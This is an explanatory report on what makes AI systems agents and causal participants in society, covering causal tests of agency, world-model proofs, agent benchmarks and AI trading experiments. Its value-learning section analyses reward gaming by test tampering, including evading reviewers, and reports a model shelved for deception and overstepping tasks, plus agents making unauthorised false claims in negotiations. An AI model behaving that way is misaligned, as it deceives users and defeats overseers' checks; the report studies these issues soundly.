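# Whether AI systems will become causal participants in society

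## What does it mean to be a causal participant in society?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions through tools, with limited human direction. Most agents combine a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text, with software that lets it search the web, run code, send messages or pay for things. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe an agent asked to buy a cinema ticket. It looks up showings and reviews, weighs them against what the person liked before, and buys the ticket without needing a prompt for each step. Other AI systems already pilot vehicles, make financial trades and regulate industrial processes. Machines have done people's work for centuries without anyone counting them as members of the economy, and whether AI systems are different depends first on what "taking part" means.

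In this report, a system is a causal participant in society if its actions change social outcomes, its choices respond to their expected consequences, and others adjust their behavior to it. Many familiar things meet one or two of these conditions. The second condition is the hardest to define, and most of what follows is about it.

### A storm, a firm and a defendant

A storm that closes a port raises the price of shipping. The storm is only a cause, because it would have taken the same track if the port had been empty. Everitt, Hammond and colleagues, who use causal models to study AI safety, make the same point with the example of an asteroid on course for Earth, which does not intend harm and will not resist if someone pushes it aside.

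A firm that sets a price is a cause of what its customers pay, and it is an agent because it chooses that price based on what it expects customers to do.

A person or company can also take part in society by being answerable, meaning that others can demand an explanation of its conduct and make it bear the consequences. Being answerable does not require a humanlike mind. Chai and Railton point out that a corporation has no unified psyche or moral emotions, yet the authorities can fine it, declare it bankrupt or break it up. On their account, it is enough that the corporation can pursue goals, follow or violate norms, and gain or lose from how others treat it.

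These senses come apart in both directions. A mouse is an agent and nobody's defendant, while a landlord may have to answer for a boiler that is no agent at all. (How much of an outcome to trace to each of several causes is a further matter, and belongs with responsibility for harm.)

### Models and interventions

Distinguishing an agent from a mere cause requires working out what would have happened if things had been different. The usual tool is a structural causal model, which consists of a set of variables and an equation for each that gives its value in terms of the other variables and random outside factors.

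Suppose a hypothetical lunch shop sets its price in pounds by the rule P = 10 − 4W, where W is 1 on a wet day and 0 on a dry one, and sells S = 100 − 5P − 40W lunches. It sells 50 lunches at £10 on dry days and 30 at £6 on wet days. Someone who reads only the till records sees that sales are low when prices are low, and may conclude that discounts drive customers away.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, as an experimenter would. In the model, one replaces the equation for P with P = 6 and leaves the equation for S unchanged. On a dry day the shop now sells 100 − 30 = 70 lunches, so the discount gains 20 customers. The records were misleading because rain caused both the low price and the low sales. A soft intervention changes how one variable depends on another without fixing its value. For example, if customers became twice as sensitive to price, 5P in the sales equation would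 become 10P. Tests for agency mostly use soft interventions.

### The mouse and the cheese

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) proposed what it describes as the first formal causal definition of agents. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A policy is the rule that determines what a system does based on what it observes.

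Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it moves as it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that chooses right can succeed in two ways: it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or it slips and the cheese happens to be on the left. The chances of success are therefore:

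- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

If the cheese is moved so that 0.9 becomes 0.1, the two figures swap and left becomes the better choice. Left is also better if the cheese is back on the right but the ice is bad enough that the mouse slips three times in four, because the mouse then has to aim left to land right. If both change at once, right is best again. A mouse whose choices follow this pattern is choosing in order to get the cheese, which is what the definition is meant to detect.

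The mouse has to be able to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues distinguish a change that lasts many rounds, which the mouse can learn about, from one that happens in a single round after its habits have settled. Failing to respond to the second kind is not evidence against its agency. Neuroscientists run much the same test on real animals. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) uses records of nine mice over 64 sessions with two water spouts, only one of which gave a reward. The spouts swapped roles once a mouse had collected 75% of the rewards over the last 15 steps, which happened three times in a session of roughly 100 steps. The mouse had to work out each new arrangement from its failures.

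The same method separates ends from means. Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese by coin toss, wherever the mouse ends up. A mouse that wants cheese will stop adjusting to the ice, because its position was only a means to the cheese and no longer matters. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues turn such tests into an algorithm. They prove that it recovers who decides what, and for what ends, provided that every agent chooses optimally and the experimenter can alter every mechanism in the model. No real organism or firm always chooses optimally. In a thread about the paper on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, one of its authors conceded that no one can yet run a procedure that lists all the agents in an environment. On this view, the experiment is valuable because it could be run in principle, which constrains the argument even when nobody runs it.

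### A rock, a thermostat and a price list

Kenton and colleagues imagine a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. It stops the water perfectly, but it is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A definition of agency based only on what a thing does, and how well, could not exclude the rock.

A thermostat fails the test on its own but passes when taken together with its design process. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Designers who had known about the rewiring, however, would have built a different thermostat.

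A shop's pricing system may or may not be an agent. In the invented lunch shop, £10 and £6 were the prices that brought in the most revenue on dry and wet days. Suppose customers become twice as price-sensitive, so that dry-day sales are 100 − 10P. At £10 the shop now sells nothing, and its best price is £5, which sells 50 lunches and brings in £250. Software that holds a two-line table, £10 for dry and £6 for wet, will keep charging £10 on dry days; the agent was the owner who wrote the table. Software that re-estimates demand from each week's sales and picks the price with the highest expected revenue will lower its dry-day price towards £5 without anyone's intervention. The two programs might have charged identical prices for years before the change, so observing them over that time would not have distinguished them.

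The second program's agency is still narrow. It adapts to price sensitivity but probably not to a rival opening next door. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues therefore treat adaptation as a matter of degree, and suggest measuring how fast a system adapts, how well, and to how wide a range of changes. Chai and Railton are more willing to attribute agency to simple systems. They rate systems on seven capacities, including planning, learning and autonomy, and see little reason to deny that a robot vacuum cleaner has some agency if it maps its room. They do deny agency to a speck of dust that happens to trace the same path.

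### Frozen policies and fresh news

Much of AI is built with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its parameters to earn more. Developers then usually freeze the parameters and deploy the resulting policy. Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, since it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They generally do not count the frozen policy as one. Like a thermostat, it suits the conditions it was made for and does not adapt if they change.

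A commenter in the LessWrong thread objected that the definition leaves open what counts as a policy, for example whether a spinal reflex does. The authors replied that a reflex inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers, and that there may be a narrower class of "proper agents" which adapt by themselves. Humans would belong to this class because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

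A language model does not fit neatly into either category. Its parameters normally stay fixed after deployment, but it responds to the text in its context, meaning the instructions, documents and results it currently has to work with. For example, a purchasing agent that reads that a supplier has gone bankrupt can order elsewhere. Whether the news changed the agent's policy depends on the definition of policy. If the policy is the entire mapping from possible texts to actions, training fixed it, and the bankruptcy is just another input. If the policy is the rule the agent was following on this job, the news changed it. The formalism allows both definitions because the modeller chooses the variables.

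The second description is better for social questions. Under the first, a person is also a fixed mapping from life history to action, so nobody ever adapts to anything. The supplier's competitors care that the orders moved, and that they moved because keeping the old choice would no longer have gotten the goods delivered.

This reading does not make the model a learner. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) argues that a frozen model reasoning over a temporary context is not continually learning, because the system itself retains no update, though an external memory can carry notes from one attempt to the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a model can adjust its responses without having any permission or interface to act on the world. Both points are right, but neither conflicts with the definition, which requires that the policy would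 differ but not that the difference last. A model's parameters can also be updated during use. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compared 14 ways for agents built on a small open model to adapt during use, some by keeping experience in context and some by updating the parameters. The highest success rate, 51.6% over 109 tasks, came from combining the two.

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave people and frozen language models a task similar to the moved cheese. Each nonsense word had a correct response, left or right, and at unannounced moments all the correct responses reversed together. A subject who understands this can switch every answer after a single mistake. In the sessions that showed such inference, accuracy straight after the first error was over 90% for people and about 80% for models.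 These figures overstate how well both groups did, because Zeng and Wang selected the sessions by accuracy on that same trial, so the frequency of such sessions is more informative. They were markedly rarer among models than among people. In one set of open models, they made up 16.2% of all sessions, rising to 76.1% after training on sequences from the task.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested agents in conditions closer to real work. They took computer tasks that agents could already do, kept the goal, and changed something the known solution relied on, for example by making the folder it wrote to read-only. They kept a variant only if the original reference solution failed in it and a revised one succeeded. Across seven models on the largest of three task sets, average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. GPT-5.5 fell from 97.0% to 74.5%,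 despite having the advantage of being used to check that the altered tasks were solvable. Telling the agents what had changed, but not what to do about it, recovered a substantial fraction of the loss. This matches Kenton and colleagues' condition that the mouse be aware of the move. The partial recovery suggests that part of the difficulty is recognising the change and part is adapting to it.

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai et al., 2026), a later benchmark with newer models, supports the same conclusion. It had eight models discover a hidden rule by experiment, then changed the rule without notice. On a scale where random choice earns 0 and perfect choice 100, the best model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, scored 67 and the weakest 8. Keeping the rule constant raised scores by 6.2 points on average, and giving agents the evidence they otherwise had to seek out raised them by 9.4. Each change replaced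 one factor in the rule and reversed the direction of another, much as moving the cheese does, and the agents often identified only part of what had changed. On this evidence, current language-model agents do change course when the consequences of their actions change, but they do so unevenly, and they do better when they are given the evidence than when they have to find it themselves.

### Does the answer depend on who draws the diagram?

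If a thermostat passes a test for agency when its designers are included and fails when they are left out, agency may seem to depend on how we describe the system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), including *Discovering Agents* co-author Jonathan Richens, argue for something close to this in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They hold that whether a system counts as an agent depends on four prior choices: where to draw its boundary, which causal variables to include, what counts as a meaningful goal, and what counts as adaptation. The same thermostat can count as an agent under one set of choices and not under another. Kenton and colleagues accept that their own method also depends on such choices. If a decision is missing from the list of variables, their algorithm will label its effects as decisions.

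*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of perspective and could not be an objective feature of a system. That does not seem to follow. Once someone has fixed the boundary, the change and the time allowed for a response, whether the system adapts is a matter of fact, and two observers who disagree can run the experiment. The intervention also partly addresses a concern of Abel and colleagues, who note that one can credit a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, with the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. Passive observation cannot refute this, but changing what the setting does to the room at least shows whether the room's temperature affects the output.

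The objection still shows that anyone who calls an AI system an agent should state their frame, including what they count as part of the system. For an AI agent in a firm, "the system" might mean the model, the model with its memory and tools, or all of that plus the staff who rewrite its instructions every week. The last of these will nearly always qualify as an agent because it includes people, so a claim that the AI system itself is an agent has to hold with those people left out.

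### The working definition

The three-part definition of a causal participant is this report's own. Its first two conditions correspond to being a cause and being an agent, and the third adds what makes the matter social. Each has its own experiment:

- Change what the system does and hold the rest fixed. Do prices, jobs or contracts come out differently?
- Change what its actions lead to, and let it find out. Does it choose differently?
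- Change the system's policy, and let others find out. Do they behave differently?

A storm meets the first condition, and it meets the third because people board up their windows, but it fails the second. The lunch shop's price table also fails the second. A chess program that trains only against copies of itself may meet the second, but it affects no one. The shop's self-adjusting program would meet all three once regular customers started waiting for its cheaper days.

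People can also be the environment to which a system adapts. Kenton and colleagues analyse a content recommender that selects items to get clicks, which it predicts using a model of its users. Developers commonly fit such a model to past behaviour. If they do, a change in how items shift people's opinions changes the predicted clicks, and therefore what the system recommends. The system is then adapting to its own effect on people's opinions, even if nobody designed it to.

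An AI system can be a causal participant in society without being answerable for what it does. People disagree about who should answer for the actions of such systems, and making answerability a condition would settle that question by definition.

The economic decisions that AI agents already make are a test of the first condition. The second depends on whether AI systems can model the world, plan and learn what people value. Two disputes also bear on it, one over whether a system that serves someone else's goals is an actor or an instrument, and the other over whether such systems could come to act with nobody directing them. The third condition concerns how AI agents change what other people and agents do. This includes dependence, where people have adjusted to a system so much that losing it would leave them worse off than if they had never had it. The remaining sense of taking part covers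 who is responsible for harm and whom the law holds accountable for it. A system could meet all three conditions without settling either question.

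## Can AI systems model the world, plan and learn values?

Current AI systems can model the world, plan and learn values to a useful degree, though unevenly. In late 2026, the best agents can work out how unfamiliar software behaves, and they succeed a little under half the time on real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They often predict what people want well, but developers cannot yet ensure that a system acts on that prediction when a different action would score higher.

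A causal participant must be able to model the world and plan, at least a little, because its choices must respond to their expected consequences. It does not have to share anyone's values, since an agent pursuing the wrong goal responds to consequences as much as one pursuing the right goal. Value learning affects whom the agent's choices serve.

### What an adaptable agent must have learned

A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict the results of its actions. Some programs have one by design, such as a chess engine that tries out moves on a stored board. Language models have no such component. Researchers long disagreed about whether a capable system needs a world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a machine could function by reacting to what it senses.

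*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must learn an approximate causal model of its environment to keep choosing well after many different interventions on that environment. The paper measures how well the agent chooses by its regret, the gap between the expected payoff of the best possible policy and that of the agent's own. If regret stays low across a large enough set of interventions, the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the payoff. The reconstruction is exact when regret is zero, and for small regret its error grows in proportion to the regret.

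The proof uses the points at which the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose a street trader stocks either umbrellas or sunglasses each morning, earning 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. It rains on 30% of days, so the trader stocks sunglasses. An experimenter then turns on a rain machine with probability q and tells the trader what q is. The chance of rain becomes q + 0.3(1 − q), which reaches 50% when q is 2/7, or about 0.29, and a good trader switches to umbrellas at that point. Someone who sees only q and what the trader stocks can then calculate how often it rains without the machine: (0.5 − 2/7) / (1 − 2/7) = 0.3.

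The trader's choices reveal causal structure in the same way. Low air pressure causes rain, while a low barometer reading only accompanies it. If the experimenter pushes the needle down by hand and tells the trader, a good trader ignores the needle. If the experimenter could lower the pressure itself, the trader would switch to umbrellas at a smaller q. A trader who had learned only that low readings go with rain would wrongly treat the pushed needle as a sign of rain, much as someone relying on the lunch shop's till records would misjudge the effect of discounts. Richens and Everitt's own example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that affects their illnesses. The doctor cannot experiment on them, so they must know how the treatment acts on diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

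The theorem needs strong assumptions. The agent must do well under every mixture of a broad class of interventions, on every variable in the environment. The best choice must depend on the state of the environment, since otherwise an ignorant agent could do just as well. Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent knows which change has occurred, but this barely limits the result, because coping with an unannounced change takes at least as much knowledge. The most problematic assumption for social questions is that the decision affects the payoff but not the environment. The umbrella trader meets this assumption as long as the stall is small. A trader who bought every umbrella in the city would change the price, and the proof would no longer apply. Richens and Everitt expect that it could be extended.

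### Agents whose actions change the world

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study environments that the agent's actions change. Their environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to others with fixed probabilities. They vary the agent's goals but not the environment. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals. The agent's success rate may fall short of the best possible rate by at most a fraction δ.

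The proof estimates probabilities in the environment from the agent's choices between goals. For example, the mouse on the ice moves as it intended with probability 0.75. Before attempting the same move 100 times, it chooses between two goals: to succeed at most k times, or to succeed more than k times. A capable mouse chooses "more" when k is 60 and "at most" when k is 90, and it switches when k is near 75. Dividing the switching point by the number of attempts estimates the probability. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the whole environment. The experimenter only has to see the choices, so the method could work on a commercial model whose parameters are secret.

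If P is the true probability of some outcome, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate is off by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the mouse, with P = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives 0.20 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 11, 0.09 at depth 51 and 0.03 at depth 501. An agent that can pursue long sequences of sub-goals must therefore have an accurate model. At depth 1 the formula guarantees nothing, and a better proof would not change this. Richens and colleagues show that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action can be optimal even though the probabilities cannot be inferred from its choices.

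The 2025 proof covered only agents that never choose at random and can see the full state of their environment. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removed both restrictions, but for agents that randomise, δ has to be below one half. This is because an agent that tosses a coin between two goals achieves at least half the best possible success rate without knowing anything about either.

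Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents they had trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the guarantee did not apply to them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

### Does a language model qualify?

The theorems establish that an agent has a model of its environment if it copes with a wide enough range of changes or goals. Applying them to a given language model requires showing that it copes, and the evidence for that is patchy. The agents that Singh and colleagues tested often failed once a familiar computer task changed. Such an agent may have only a partial model, or it may have a better model than its behaviour suggests and plan badly with it, a possibility that Richens and colleagues raise themselves.

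The proofs show that an agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. Evidence of use has to come from intervening inside the network. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a GPT-style model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network formed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in the training data. This is good evidence that the network used its model, but Othello, with 64 squares and no hidden information, is much simpler than most real-world settings.

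The meaning of "world model" also varies between fields. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, distinguishes between predicting one step ahead, simulating many steps under alternative actions, and revising the model when its predictions fail. It also separates physical, digital, social and scientific environments, because each obeys different rules. An agent working in software usually finds out within seconds whether a command worked, while one dealing with people has to predict what they believe and want, and what norms they will follow.

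Output that looks right is weak evidence that an AI system can model the world, plan or learn values. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory points out in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) that a video generator can produce very realistic footage and still be an unreliable guide to action if it loses track of what is out of view or wrongly predicts the effects of an intervention. Similarly, a fluent paragraph about how a competitor will respond to a price cut does little to show that the system that wrote it can predict the response.

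The most impressive recent result comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test that places a system in unfamiliar interactive environments. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model of that name scored 99.9%. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, adds that the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. MindStudio, a software company, objects that OpenAI tested Astra with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, then compared its score with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. This makes the comparison unfair but does little to weaken Astra's own result, because products built on such models may preserve their reasoning too. The more serious limitation is that the test's environments are small and self-contained. A market is more like AdaExploreBench, where the rules changed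 without notice and even the best model fell well short of a perfect score.

### From a model to a plan

Planning means using a model to compare courses of action before committing to one. A classical planning program lists the available actions, predicts the results of each and of the actions that could follow, and picks the best sequence. A language-model agent works more loosely. It writes out an approach, divides the job into steps, carries out a step with a tool, reads the result and revises the remaining steps.

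Long tasks are hard because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake will finish a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the probability rises to about 90%. Small gains in reliability, or in noticing and repairing mistakes, make much longer tasks possible. This is one reason evaluators measure agents by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person.

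METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, made this measure well known with a chart of the task lengths at which models succeed 50% or 80% of the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the chart overstates what agents can do at work, because a computer must be able to mark the tasks, which favours clear-cut ones. He prefers data from inside companies, and finds that the task length agents handle there with 80% success has grown much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

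The fullest data of that kind comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November edition of a report on its own researchers' use of agents. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. If success changes with task length at about the rate the two October figures imply, the agents succeed half the time on tasks of roughly two hours. This length is inferred from only two broad bands, and OpenAI had to estimate both the task lengths and the success rates.

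The averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring a training run, 35% of those involving launching one, and 25% of those involving writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists other rates from the report, including 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure.

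OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), so part of the rise since March may not reflect greater ability. Staff may have learned which tasks suit an agent, which would raise the success rate, or they may trust agents more and give them harder tasks, which would lower it.

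### Knowing what is worth doing

A test by the research group Epoch AI avoids the problem of changing tasks by fixing them in advance. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had models do jobs that Epoch's staff do regularly and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round used six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

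Hong (2026) reported on newer models in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. Most of these are failures to judge which plan to follow or when to drop one.

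*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by a team based at Princeton, found the same weakness over a longer period. The team gave frontier agents the research questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, on the basis of poor or synthetic data. They never fundamentally changed approach afterwards, and they finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent. The papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. There were only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have favoured their own approach. But the team also spent over a hundred hours analysing logs of what the agents did, which do not depend on the reviewers' preferences.

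Other demonstrations suggest the opposite. Anthropic reports that an engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop, with its own drivers, windows and installer. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a looser assignment, which was to start a business that earns at least $20,000 a year and takes no more than 20 minutes of the owner's time a month. Fable 5.2 screened 22 ideas, chose a service that tells equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the service's first issues. This doesn't show that anyone will pay for it.

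Both are one-off demonstrations, and people tend to publish the ones that work. They are still hard to reconcile with the idea that agents cannot plan beyond a few hours. Building an operating system seems to suit agents better than research does because they get feedback sooner. They can test each part as they go and see whether the system starts or crashes, while a research direction may look fine for days before anyone can tell that it won't produce results.

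At OpenAI, AI agents have moved some way from carrying out plans towards making them. They took on more coding and experiments between January and August 2026, but staff still rarely used them for high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Infobae reports that some researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant, and one credited Codex with key insights.

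### Learning from comparisons

Nobody can write down everything people want from an assistant, so developers have systems learn it from examples. In the usual method, a person (or another AI system standing in for one) reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score, so that the scores predict the choices. The Bradley–Terry formula connects the two. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

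probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Fitting works backwards from the raters' choices to the scores. If raters choose A in 80 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting difference is ln(80/20), or about 1.4. Once the reward model predicts choices well, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

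The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and the scores cannot show whether the better answer is any good. A 73% preference for A may mean that everyone slightly prefers it and sometimes wavers, or that 73% of people firmly want A and 27% firmly want B. Both cases produce the same fitted scores, and a system trained on them will favour A for everyone unless it has some other way to tell people apart. Raters also judge an answer when they read it, which for medical or financial advice may be years before anyone knows how it turned out.

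### Reading goals from behaviour

People's behaviour also reveals what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding the goal that would best explain someone's behaviour. Richens and colleagues compare it with planning and with their own theorem. Planning derives behaviour from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a world model and behaviour, and their theorem derives the world model from behaviour and goals. Anyone who infers a person's goals from behaviour therefore has to assume something about what that person believes.

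Someone's behaviour in one setting may not reveal their goal. A commuter who always travels by bus may dislike driving, be saving money, or not have heard about the new train. Watching her for another month will not show which, but raising the bus fare might, since someone who is saving money would be more likely to switch. Richens and colleagues cite a general result by Amin and Singh that fully determining a goal requires seeing optimal behaviour in several different environments. Real people are harder to learn from because they do not behave optimally. A method that assumes they do will infer that a smoker who has failed to quit four times wants to smoke.

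AI agents mostly infer wishes from words and context, as they did for traders in Project Deal, an experimental marketplace. They often miss things a person would not think to mention. ShellBench, a benchmark that draws on more than 10 million anonymised interactions with AI agents, gives agents everyday tasks involving emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school in 79.5% of cases. About 10% of the attempts that got the right result still broke at least one safety requirement.

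### Predicting a wish and being guided by it

The school figure doesn't show why an agent would forget the child. The agent may have failed to work out that picking the child up mattered, or it may have worked this out and given it no weight. More knowledge of people would fix only the first problem. A con artist, for example, understands what the victim wants but uses that understanding to cheat them.

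Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, describe agents that hold beliefs about how things are in one part of the model and preferences about outcomes in another, and use both to choose an action. Such an agent could believe that the user wants the cheaper flight while its own preferences concern something unrelated. Language models aren't divided this neatly, but the distinction still applies to what they do, and the method that separated ends from means in the mouse can test for it. As long as the user and the grader want the same thing, nobody can tell by watching a system whether it is guided by the user's wishes or by the grade. Experimenters can therefore change what the user wants while the grader keeps rewarding the same answers, then change what earns a high grade while the user's wishes stay the same. A system guided by the user's wishes will follow the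 first change, and one guided by the grade will follow the second.

Training often gives AI systems knowledge of what people want without making them act on it. One reason is reward gaming, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Suppose a coding agent scores 1 when its program passes a set of tests and 0 when it fails. An honest attempt passes 60% of the time, but tampering with the tests works 95% of the time, so training will favour tampering. If reviewers catch a fraction c of the tampering and score it −1, tampering scores 0.95(1 − c) − c on average, which falls below 0.6 once c exceeds about 18%. Moderate vigilance would therefore be enough if every act of tampering were equally easy to catch. But an agent with a good model of its reviewers can tamper only where they are unlikely to look, so better knowledge of people makes the problem worse.

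The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, sees this pattern in GPT-6.2 Astra. He thinks the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. He bases this on his own use and other people's comments, but Epoch's figures are consistent with it. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index of benchmarks, yet scored 17 points lower when people graded real work by hand. Reward gaming could explain such a gap, but so could weaker judgement about what matters in a piece of work.

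OpenAI treats understanding and restraint as separate achievements. When it announced GPT-6 Astra, it called the model its best at matching human intent, and listed better understanding of what users mean alongside better restraint of the model's own behaviour. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

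Misunderstanding may explain some of the overstepping, since instructions are often vague about where a task ends, and that part may fade as models get better at understanding people. Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the deception, because deception generally works better the more accurately the deceiver models what the other person believes. OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release because GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved during them, but a model that could tell when it was being tested might not misbehave until after release.

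## What do AI agents already decide in economic life?

AI agents already decide what to buy, what to charge and whom to hire, and one has recommended a dismissal that its owners then carried out. The best-documented cases are experiments that AI companies set up, with small sums at stake. In everyday use, which so far is mostly programming, people usually choose the task and let the agent decide how to do it.

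A counterfactual test can be applied to each decision in such cases by asking whether things would have turned out differently if the agent had chosen otherwise and everyone else had kept to their usual rules. This is more informative than crediting the agent with the whole outcome, as headlines tend to do. Suppose an agent proposes prices for a shop, and the owner always changes them to £10. The proposals make no difference, so the decision is the owner's. It would be the agent's if the owner accepted whatever the agent proposed. Most delegation, which means handing a decision to an AI agent with or without later human review, falls between these two cases.

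### A market where agents did the trading

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market for second-hand goods in which AI agents did all the bargaining. In December 2025, 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office each spent less than ten minutes telling Claude, Anthropic's AI model, what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for each person's agent, gave each participant a $100 budget, and had the agents trade on Slack, the office messaging service. From then on, nobody could steer an agent or veto a deal. The agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

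The employees had chosen which goods to sell and the lowest prices they would take. The agents chose whom to approach, what to offer and when to settle. Nobody reviewed the deals, so a different choice by an agent would have meant a different trade. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Anthropic remarks on how well the agent had guessed his taste, but he would presumably have stopped the purchase if he could have reviewed it first. Agents also made claims that nobody had authorised. While negotiating a day out with an employee's dog, one agent said it had been slow to reply because it was busy moving house.

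Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and told participants only at the end which one was real. In two of them, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. This random assignment is an intervention in the strict sense, because participants' goods and habits did not affect which model they got and so could not explain a difference between the Opus and Haiku groups.

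Participants with Opus completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku. From the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets, Anthropic estimated that an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling the same item, and paid $2.45 less when buying it. These differences are sizeable given the median price of $12. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

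The two effects nearly cancel when both sides have the better model. Take an item that would sell for $20 between two Haiku agents. On Anthropic's estimates, its price would be:

- $22.68 if only the seller had Opus
- $17.55 if only the buyer had Opus
- $20.23 if both had Opus

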